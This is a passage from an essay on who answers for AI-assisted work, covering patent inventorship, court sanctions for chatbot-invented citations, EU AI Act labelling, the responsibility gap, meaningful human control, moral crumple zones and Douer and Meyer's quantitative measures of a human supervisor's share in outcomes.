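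According to Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, the change may make it easier to claim an AI system's idea, because recognising a valuable output and pursuing it may now be enough. That is a commentator's reading, and it fits awkwardly with the requirement of conception, which is that the inventor form a definite idea of the invention. Suppose a chemist asks a model for molecules that block a certain enzyme, and the model proposes 40, with their structures and a method of making them. She sees that the seventeenth is promising. She now has a definite idea of the molecule, but so would anyone who had read the list. If reading is enough, conception requires very little, and if it isn't, a valuable molecule may have no inventor. Calling the model laboratory equipment doesn't resolve this, because ordinary equipment doesn't propose molecules.

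The chemist would own no copyright in a picture she picked out of 40, but if the commentator is right, picking a molecule could make her its inventor. To patent it, she would still have to show that the molecule is new and not obvious, and publish how to make it. The public would therefore get something from her patent that it would not get from Allen's copyright.

### A lawyer's signature

The clearest rules on adoption apply to court filings. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each document she presents to the court. By presenting it, she certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports her legal claims. The rule applies regardless of who wrote the text, and partners were signing briefs written by their juniors long before AI.

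*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in federal court in New York in June 2023, applied this to text from a chatbot. Roberto Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents to support Mata's injury claim against the airline Avianca and received several that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had not used ChatGPT, signed the filing without reading any of the cases.

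Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, and he relied on the lawyers' existing duty to make sure their filings are accurate. Because he had raised the matter himself, he had to find bad faith. He did so partly because the lawyers kept defending the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court had been unable to find them. LoDuca was responsible for the false citations because he had signed the filing, but the fine depended on what he knew and did. If he had checked carefully and been deceived by a convincing forgery, he would probably have escaped punishment, even though the false citations would still have been in his filing.

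Later judges have applied the same reasoning to lawyers who had even less to do with the software. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco, in Alabama, removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* over invented citations that only one of them had obtained from ChatGPT. She thought fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. In England, a solicitor in *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank* put his client's legal research into a court document. The client had used AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator and found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research.

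In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. He had written a draft himself, had ChatGPT improve it and filed the result without reading it through. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were invented. The judges held that no lawyer should file a citation that he has not personally read and checked. They also declined to award the other side its legal fees, because its lawyers had not noticed the fake quotations. Those lawyers had every reason to look for mistakes, so their failure suggests that a supervisor who only reads a fluent text will often miss them too.

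Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court filings. By the end of 2025 it contained several hundred decisions, many of them about people who represented themselves. The database shows that such filings continued after a well-publicised fine in 2023. It includes only falsehoods that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so it can't show how often lawyers check their filings properly.

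Strict rules are easier to justify for lawyers than for most other supervisors. The loan officer with 63 seconds per file can't do what the law expects of her. A lawyer usually has days, can delete any sentence, and can look up a case in a few minutes, so she has no urgent reason to sign before checking the cases.

### Editorial responsibility in the EU

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The provision takes effect in August 2026.

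Suppose a local newspaper uses an AI system to report on a council vote about a new road. If an editor checks the report and the newspaper takes responsibility for publishing it, the report needs no label. If the system posts reports to the website without a check, they need labels even if the newspaper accepts full responsibility for them. An anonymous website would have to label its reports even if somebody had reviewed them carefully, because nobody would have taken responsibility for them.

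Different people can meet the two conditions. A freelance editor may review the text while the company that owns the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. When a lawyer signs a text, by contrast, the person who vouches for it is also the one who should have checked it. Review under Article 50(4) is optional, unlike the human oversight that Article 14 of the Act requires for high-risk systems, but it can remove the duty to disclose that AI generated the text.

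A publisher with 300 machine-written articles a day may be tempted to pay one person to approve them all, since the labelling exemption sets no minimum for how carefully she must read. The first draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, addressed this by asking publishers who rely on the exemption to record who held editorial responsibility, how they organised the review, and when somebody approved the final version. Such records would expose a publisher with no reviewer. They would be less effective against one whose reviewer approves an article every 90 seconds, unless an inspector also compared the approval times and looked at what she had changed.

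The exemption makes sense if the label is meant mainly to warn people about text that nobody has vouched for, though readers may want to know that a machine wrote an article however well an editor checked it. A newspaper that publishes a deepfake, a realistic AI-made picture or recording that could pass for genuine, must disclose this even after an editor has reviewed it. Treating deepfakes differently from text is defensible, because an editor can correct a false sentence by checking the facts, but checking cannot make a fabricated photograph a record of something that happened.

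### Authorship of research papers

Scholars sign papers both to claim credit and to vouch for the contents. A scholar who uses an AI system may be able to vouch for a result without deserving credit for it, for instance when the system finds a proof that the mathematician who publishes it could not have found.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors both to help create a paper and to adopt it as their own. Authors must have contributed substantially to the research, and must have drafted the paper or revised it critically. They must also approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. Since 2023 the committee has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

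If only humans may be authors, readers can find someone to answer their questions, but they may praise a scholar for an idea that came from a machine. Naming the system as an author would show more accurately where the idea came from, but a system can't lose a job or a reputation over an error. A paper could avoid most of these problems by stating separately who found the result and who vouches for it, as a film's credits distinguish the writer from the producer.

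In mathematics, when a computer has checked every step of a proof, an author's signature adds little to anyone's confidence that the theorem is true. A human can still add an explanation of why it is true and what else it might be useful for.

### Answerable for a text without owning it

Suppose an American lawyer has an AI system write an entire brief, reads it quickly and files it. The brief is excellent except for one invented precedent, and a court may fine her for that precedent. If a rival copies the excellent pages into his own brief, she probably can't stop him, because on the Copyright Office's view those pages have no author. It looks unfair to hold her responsible for the brief's error without giving her rights to the rest.

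People were held responsible for words they did not own long before AI, and few found this contradictory. A lawyer who copied a passage from an 1850 treatise gained no copyright in it, but she still had to answer to the judge if it misstated the law. A newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter can be liable for it, although the reader normally keeps the copyright.

The two rules also affect other people differently. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a work for decades, and the usual justification is that this encourages people to create. Someone who only accepts a machine's output has created little that needs encouraging. If approving output were enough for copyright, a company could generate ten million pictures, have an employee approve them in bulk, and demand money from artists whose later work resembled one of them too closely. Taking responsibility for a text,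 by contrast, takes nothing from the public. When a lawyer files a brief, the judge and the opposing party need someone to have checked it, and that lawyer is well placed to do so. Several people can also be fully responsible for the same brief, as the lawyers in *Mata* were.

It would be more worrying if a person could acquire the benefits of adoption as easily as its burdens. A signature takes only a second, so letting it create a duty is safe, but letting it create a privilege is risky. Article 50(4) grants a privilege, freedom from the label, so it requires review as well as responsibility. The medical editors let a scholar claim credit only if she has contributed to the research as well as vouching for the paper. The patent guidance is more doubtful if recognising a good output is enough, because the inventor would then gain a monopoly for an act not much more demanding than a signature.

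A 1988 British statute, by contrast, protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating them as the author. Under that rule, the lawyer might own her brief. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that no court had applied the provision to AI when the British government reviewed it, and the government has since consulted on the question again. The law can therefore grant ownership to someone who did not create a work, but that is no reason to think everyone responsible for a text should own it.

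The difference in aims does not excuse contradictory statements about the facts. A novelist might tell the Copyright Office that she determined every sentence of her book, and later tell a judge in a libel case that the software invented the offensive one without her noticing. At least one of those statements is false. The second might reduce her blame, but it would not by itself relieve her of responsibility for the sentence, because she published it under her name.

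## Ethical arguments: what control, understanding and authorship contribute

A lawyer who files a brief without reading it must answer to the judge for any invented precedent it cites. Whether she deserves blame is a moral question, and the answer usually depends on what she could have known and controlled. Supervisors of AI systems often know and control much less than a lawyer who can read a brief before filing it. Some philosophers have concluded that when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

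### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this problem its usual name. He assumes that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and whoever uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

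A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not prevent all such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to be responsible for everything they do. He also thinks society can't do without them and therefore needs a new way of dealing with the harm they cause.

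Matthias considered human supervision as a remedy for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, but dismissed it because the system was meant for places without an expert. He dismissed it too quickly, since a hospital with plenty of radiologists may still want software that marks suspect regions of a scan for them. His stronger argument is that a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than she does, or one that works too fast, such as the software running 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Many people who are formally assigned to supervise a system have one of these problems.

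The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody could have predicted this error" to "nobody is responsible". The manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes make mistakes, and can be blamed for taking that risk carelessly, for instance by providing no way to override the lift. Matthias mentions a manufacturer who fails to warn customers of known dangers, but sets the case aside as a different point. In many accidents, a failure of that kind may be the only thing anyone can be blamed for.

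Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, because we owe even our enemies that much respect. He then considers three candidates:

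- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. They also can't control what it does after it has learned from experience, any more than parents control their grown-up children.
- The commander resembles an artillery officer, who accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he would be answering for choices that were not his.
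- The machine would be responsible only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer. Sparrow believes no machine ever will.

He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument depends on what it means for a weapon to "really choose". He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery, so their commanders remained responsible. His argument concerns weapons that act on something like their own desires and values. He compares them to child soldiers, who make choices but can't be held fully responsible for them. A drone that attacks any tank within ten kilometres does not obviously belong in this group, because an artillery shell may also surprise the commander who uses it.

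Sparrow granted that having a person approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to stop requiring approval as combat became too fast and enemies learned to cut the radio links. He also saw a problem that approval doesn't solve. A fighter pilot may rely on a display in which software has labelled each aircraft as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, the pilot may make a reasonable decision to fire and still kill the wrong people. Nearly every supervisor of an AI system is in this pilot's position to some degree.

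### Is there really a gap?

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle and contends that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent idea. The objection can be put as a dilemma: either a weapon only does what people built and ordered it to do, in which case those people are responsible, or it truly decides for itself, in which case it is responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the second possibility, arguing that future military robots could deserve blame. Sparrow had anticipated this, arguing that a robot that could suffer punishment would matter morally as much as a human soldier, so an army that sent it to war would no longer be sparing its soldiers.

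Child soldiers are a middle case that the dilemma leaves out, but such a case need not leave a gap in responsibility. The adults who give a ten-year-old a rifle are to blame for whatever he predictably does with it, even if they never ordered a particular killing. People can likewise be to blame for deploying a dangerous machine, though there may be no one to blame for a particular death in the way a murderer is.

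Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose closing the responsibility gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, an arrangement they call a "blank check".

A promise can create a duty to explain, to compensate or to resign, but it can't make someone guilty of something he neither did nor could have prevented. A man who guarantees his brother's loan owes the money if his brother doesn't pay, but he isn't the one who squandered it. The proposal is still useful, because a general who has made such a promise has a strong reason to test the weapon before using it. But the requirement of high standing is essential. If a benefits agency made its most junior caseworkers sign such a promise as a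 condition of employment, they could neither test the software nor safely refuse to sign, and their signatures would mainly protect their managers.

Others could reply that some gap is tolerable. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does with many accidents through taxes and insurance. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons whose use typically leaves nobody responsible.

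A responsibility gap seems tolerable when money can compensate for the loss and nobody created the gap on purpose. A missed meeting passes this test, but the bombing of a column of prisoners fails it, as does a wrongly refused loan when the bank gave its officer 63 seconds to read the file. The officer may have a good excuse, but that excuse doesn't cover the managers who set her caseload.

### Tracking and tracing

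If control makes people responsible, the kind of control matters. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough, since someone in the loop may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call one of them *tracking*. The system, including the people and procedures around it, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. As well as getting the right result, it must be a system that would have acted differently if the morally important facts had been different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting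 system would have the same fault if it identified fighters by the long objects they carry and so treated a farmer's spade as a rifle.

The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly blame her for those effects. The UN's 2026 weapons text contains only the first requirement, that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

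Tracing can lead back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. He should check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he doesn't, and then can't prevent a crash, he may be responsible for it. If he did check, responsibility may trace back to the designers instead.

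A gap can open even when everybody is competent and well-meaning. The programmers may know a weapon's limits exactly but assume that the commander is responsible for using it properly. The commander may accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing then fails, because it requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its proper use.

An officer who approves every target on his screen makes no difference to tracking. If the software can recognise a school and removes it from the list, the system responds to a moral reason, but the officer has contributed nothing. If the software can't recognise a school, the officer doesn't notice it either, and the strike goes ahead.

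The tracing condition is less clear. It requires only that someone be in a position to understand the system, so an officer who had a week to study its error rates but didn't may satisfy it. If he does, the army has someone to blame, but his presence doesn't make its weapons safer. An officer who never had access to the error rates doesn't satisfy the condition, and responsibility passes to whoever assigned him the role, provided that person understood the system.

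The account doesn't specify whose reasons a system must track, or how reliably, on the grounds that both depend on the setting. It allows the reasons to be those of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while the person supervising it adds nothing, in which case there is little basis for calling its output the supervisor's. On this account, a commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon incapable of lawful attacks also has meaningful control over it. This seems right, though it sounds odd, because nobody would be more clearly to blame.

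### A veto that does not work

People often try to escape blame by saying "I had no choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this excuse to the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. If the principle is true, a supervisor with no veto can't be morally responsible for what she approves.

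Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, argued against the principle with a case in which one man, Black, wants another, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black will force Jones to do it if he seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems fully responsible because Black had no influence on what he did.

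A targeting console could work the same way. Suppose a strike will go ahead whichever button an officer presses, but he doesn't know this. He studies the evidence, decides that the strike is right and presses "approve", which launches it. He could not have stopped the strike, but that doesn't excuse him, since he would have pressed the same button if the other one had worked.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Fischer sided with Frankfurt, arguing that responsibility need not require control, meaning the power to do otherwise. In later work with Mark Ravizza, he distinguished that power from *guidance control*. Their example is a driving-school car with two sets of controls. A learner steers right, and the instructor would have steered right if the learner had tried to steer elsewhere. The learner could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still guides it.

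Fischer and Ravizza think a person guides an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. It responds to reasons if, in a suitable range of cases, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would act on it. The requirement that it be the person's own rules out brainwashing, for example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that making the process one's own involves accepting that others may hold one accountable for the results. They apply this to tossing a coin, where a person who settles an important matter this way can't blame the coin afterwards.

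The officer who studied the evidence guided his approval, even though his veto didn't work. A second officer has a working veto, but after six hours he presses "approve" at every chime, and would do so even if the screen showed a hospital. He could veto, but he isn't guiding what he does, and any blame must trace back to how he fell into the habit. A working veto is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of control.

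Some philosophers think Frankfurt's stories prove less than this. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains a common response, the "flicker of freedom". Black can act only if Jones first gives some sign that he is about to decide differently, so Jones had an alternative, which was to give the sign. This matters for supervisors. The first officer could have pressed "reject", and although the strike would still have gone ahead, he would have refused his part in it.

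*Defending the principle of alternate possibilities* (Copp, 1997) argues that blame requires alternatives, because blaming someone implies that he ought to have acted differently, which is true only if he could have. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* also rejects Frankfurt's argument, although its author shares his view that people can be responsible in a world where every event has a sufficient cause. If these critics are right, the first officer may not be to blame for the strike itself. He can still be to blame for approving it, if the target was a bad one, because he could have refused.

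### What an unused veto adds

The officer with the dummy button took an action that launched the strike. Supervisors on the loop are different, because the system runs whether or not they act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a required approval to a gate and a veto to a switch.

Baum and Laux also consider a person who can only switch a process off, and who watches it and deliberately lets it run. Her restraint makes no causal difference to that output, which would have appeared anyway. They argue that it still has value, because it certifies the output and because she would have stopped a defective one. But that is true only if she is paying attention and can recognise a defect. If she is asleep, her switch makes the system no safer but still exposes her to blame when something goes wrong.

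An operator's power to stop a system exposes her to blame because people can be responsible for omissions, and whether someone could have acted otherwise seems to matter more for omissions than for actions. Fischer and Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. They judge that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he is to blame for not trying. Similarly, suppose an air-defence battery fires by itself at an airliner while its operator looks on. If the abort switch is broken, she can't be responsible for failing to stop the missile, but if it works and she had time to use it, she can.

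A supervisor is responsible for an omission only if she had a duty to intervene, a working veto, enough time, and some way of knowing that she needed to act. A visitor to the control room might also have reached the switch, but stopping missiles was not his job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the duty to intervene in its definition of oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation must explicitly assign people to it and train them.

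Even then, letting something happen doesn't make it fully one's own act. If an AI voice tells a customer a lie and the supervisor listening in fails to cut it off, she has let the company deceive him, but she hasn't told the lie herself.

### Three roles in one sentence

The sociologist Erving Goffman thought the word "speaker" covers three roles. The *animator* produces the sounds. The *author* selects the sentiments and the words. The *principal* is the person whose position the words state and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation, one person fills all three roles.

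However, different people can easily fill these roles. When a wife tells her friends about a tactless remark that her husband made, she is the animator, but he is the author. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story of this kind and finds that the husband has to answer for the remark. Goffman also mentions simultaneous translation. If a minister reads a speech that an aide wrote and an interpreter repeats it in French, the French audience hears the interpreter, but the aide composed the text and the minister is committed to the policy.

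Supervision can make the supervisor the principal of a text, but she is its author only if she also shapes the wording. Ghostwriting is acceptable in politics because the politician is openly the principal and few people care whether she is also the author. A student who buys an essay is in a different position because the teacher wants to know what the student can write. A manager who signs a letter drafted by an AI system resembles the politician if the letter announces a decision, but the recipient of a condolence letter drafted this way may feel cheated.

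Goffman's roles are harder to assign in a soundboard call. An actor recorded the clips months earlier and software plays them, so the animator is partly someone who isn't on the call. A scriptwriter wrote each sentence, but the operator chooses which one comes next, and Goffman's description of an author includes selecting words. The operator might best be called a co-author of the conversation, though not of the sentences in it.

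The principal changes from clip to clip. The company is the principal for a clip that gives a price, because it must honour that price. For a clip of "I understand", only the operator can make the words true. She is as committed to them as if she had spoken them herself if she is listening, but if she is busy with two other callers, nobody understands and the sentence has no honest principal.

The problem is that a soundboard lets the talk continue after the operator's attention has moved elsewhere, not that the operator is multitasking. *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981) describes an auctioneer who takes bids from the room while he reports sales to a clerk through a microphone and greets friends. He manages by turning from one to another, and the others must wait for him.

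In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend these roles from speech to all human action. In a drone strike, the drone could then be the animator, the planners and their software the authors, and the commander the principal. The roles neatly describe who did what, but they don't establish blame. The lawyer who signs a brief without reading it is also its principal, and whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have checked.

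### The moral crumple zone

Organisations choose who will be the principal, and they can choose someone with very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for something they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

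Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on "human error". The operators had made mistakes, but other people had designed the misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

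Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Two of the three pilots had little experience with less automated aircraft, and skills fade when a machine does most of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially malfunctioned. A specified time to intervene can therefore add to a supervisor's blame without giving her a realistic chance of success.

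The pattern is not universal. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Her cases make the pattern plausible, but a handful of famous accidents can't show how common it is.

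The objection that supervisors will become careless if they can always blame the system has some merit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite arguments that people who depend on computers for their decisions can feel less responsible for the consequences, and they want supervisors to know that others may hold them to account. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

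But the argument from carelessness also applies to designers and managers. If the operators at Three Mile Island had taken all the blame, the managers would have had less reason to fix the pipe. Blame improves behaviour only when it falls on someone who could have acted differently. A supervisor should answer for what she could control, such as staying awake, reading the file when there was time, and reporting a workload that made proper review impossible. If she did all that and still missed the error, punishing her will only discourage others from taking the job.

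### Good oversight and ownership

Gaube and colleagues warn against the same mismatch, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Their paper grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, by catching its errors or, most demandingly, by correcting bad outputs while leaving good ones alone.

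*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a list of four things an effective overseer needs: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. The first two correspond roughly to veto power and information. The last two are easy to forget. A tired officer may lack self-control, and a caseworker trying to close 80 files before going home may not intend to look for errors.

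Baum and Laux conclude that, on this approach, somebody who clicks "approve" on everything is not an overseer, even though she is in the loop. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. They also see a conflict in asking one person to both run a process and oversee it, because she becomes part of what she is supposed to check. Where an organisation can't avoid this, they recommend adding independent people who look for patterns across many decisions, or software that shows the operator where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

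Understanding can cause a similar difficulty. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who weighs an AI system's output against her own judgement from one who thinks *through* the system. A judge who reads a risk score can still form her own view of the defendant, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because software projects them into her field of vision could not make the same judgement without it. A clinician who has worked for years with a system that predicts which patients are in danger may come to resemble the surgeon, because she has learned to see danger as the system does. She may understand the system very well and still miss the dangers it misses.

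Being the author of an act is different from being able to catch the software's errors. When a surgeon relies on software to picture the tissue, the incision is plainly her own act, because she guides the knife, knows what she is doing and answers for it. But she is poorly placed to check whether the picture is right. An auditor who studies a month of automated loan refusals made none of those decisions, yet she may discover that the software confuses people who share a name, and so prevent more harm than any of the bank's loan officers.

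## Formal measures of the human's share in an outcome

People who agree that a supervisor needs real control can still disagree about whether a particular caseworker has it, so some engineers and computer scientists have tried to express a person's part in an outcome as a number between 0 and 1. The two best-developed measures can give opposite results for the same supervisor, because one describes her effect over many cases and the other describes her part in a single outcome.

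### The uncertainty a machine leaves over

Douer and Meyer (2018; final version 2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share in an outcome as the uncertainty that remains after one knows everything the machine measured, calculated and recommended, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. The share ranges from zero, when this information is enough to predict every outcome and the human supervisor has contributed nothing of his own, to one, when it does not improve prediction at all and the outcomes depend entirely on him.

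They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.286 bits, because anyone who guesses "heads" will rarely be wrong, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. For the 95% coin, this is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.286.

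In symbols, the human's share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the outcome, Y is everything the machine took in, worked out and recommended, and H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome. H(Z | Y) is the average entropy left for someone who knows Y.

Suppose a system recommends "yes" and "no" equally often, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If she always agrees, the recommendation reveals the outcome, so her share is 0. If she reverses 5% of recommendations at random, the outcomes are still half "yes" and half "no", so their uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces this to 0.286 bits, the uncertainty of an event with a 5% chance, so her share is about 0.29. If she ignores the system and flips a coin, her share is 1.

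### Agreement rates and good judgement

The share can be much larger or smaller than the rate of disagreement. A supervisor who reverses only 2% of recommendations at random has a share of 0.14, because each rare reversal carries a lot of information. Someone who reverses every recommendation has a share of 0, because an observer can predict all her decisions.

The supervisor's share does not depend on the quality of her decisions. If the system is right 95% of the time and she reverses 5% of its answers at random, accuracy falls to 90.5%. A colleague with information that the system lacks might reverse exactly the 5% that are wrong and raise accuracy to 100%. Both have a share of 0.29 if the errors are spread evenly between "yes" and "no" and cannot be predicted from the system's data.

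Worse, a third supervisor might catch the same errors by reading the machine's data more carefully. An observer who had those data and knew how she reads them could predict each of her corrections, so her share would be 0. The measure counts only what a person adds from outside the machine, which excludes the work of a loan officer who notices something the software overlooked in the applicant's file.

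An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets is a harder case, because the system recommends striking every one. If he refuses two in a hundred at random, his share is 1, because knowing the recommendation doesn't help anyone predict his refusals. If he approves them all, the formula divides zero by zero. An analyst could avoid this only by including the people and buildings that the system examined and left off the list.

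Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified autonomous weapon whose operator has independent information and combines it rationally with the machine's. They defined skill, for both operator and machine, as the ability to tell targets from other objects. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator, the operator's share fell below 20%, and when it was more than three times as good, the share was close to 0, even though the operator always had the final word. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

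### Sorting rectangles

A rational operator is an idealisation, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predictions with the behaviour of 60 students in Tel Aviv. Each student played a factory inspector and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A square on the screen turned red or green to show a system's verdict. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

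Half the students did a hard version of the task, with a large overlap, and half did an easy one. Each worked with a weak system, which was correct on about 69% of items, and a strong one, which was correct on about 87%. They did 100 trials with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice. Afterwards they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two strong systems. One was the same as before. The other was equally good at telling defective items from good ones but extremely cautious, so it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and also 65% of the good ones.

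| Task and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, strong system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, strong but cautious system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

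The prediction is that someone who is poor at judging rectangles by eye should rely on a much better system, unless that system is so cautious that it raises the alarm over nearly everything. The students behaved as predicted.

Across the six averages, predicted shares had a correlation of 0.98 with measured shares, and measured shares had a correlation of 0.94 with felt contributions. But a correlation reflects only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the model is badly wrong about their size. In both experiments, students with the hard task and the strong system had a measured share nearly four times the predicted one. They overestimated their own ability, and their extra share consisted largely of mistakes. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square.

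The ratings also measure something narrower than a feeling of responsibility, such as whether students thought they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities. Students were asked separately whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible" for the task, and the average ratings in the first experiment ranged from 4.3 to 5.9. A student could evidently think that the system had done most of the work and that the human was still responsible. Most of the participants were engineering students, and each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. Participants also learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas a caseworker may never learn which of her refusals were wrong.

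### A single past decision

An average over many cases can't settle how to judge a single case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Whether he should have resigned depends partly on how believable the warning was at the time.

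They propose two further measures for such cases and illustrate them with an alarm. Suppose one event in five is a real threat, and an alarm raises the probability to 72%. The operator's own evidence alone would put it at 1%, and combining the two properly gives 8%. She ignores the alarm, and the threat turns out to be real. The first measure compares the combined estimate with each separate one, and by this measure 79% of the information behind her decision came from her own evidence. The second measures how reasonable her choice was, given what she knew and how bad each kind of error would be. She scores the maximum of 1, because ignoring the alarm had the better expected outcome.

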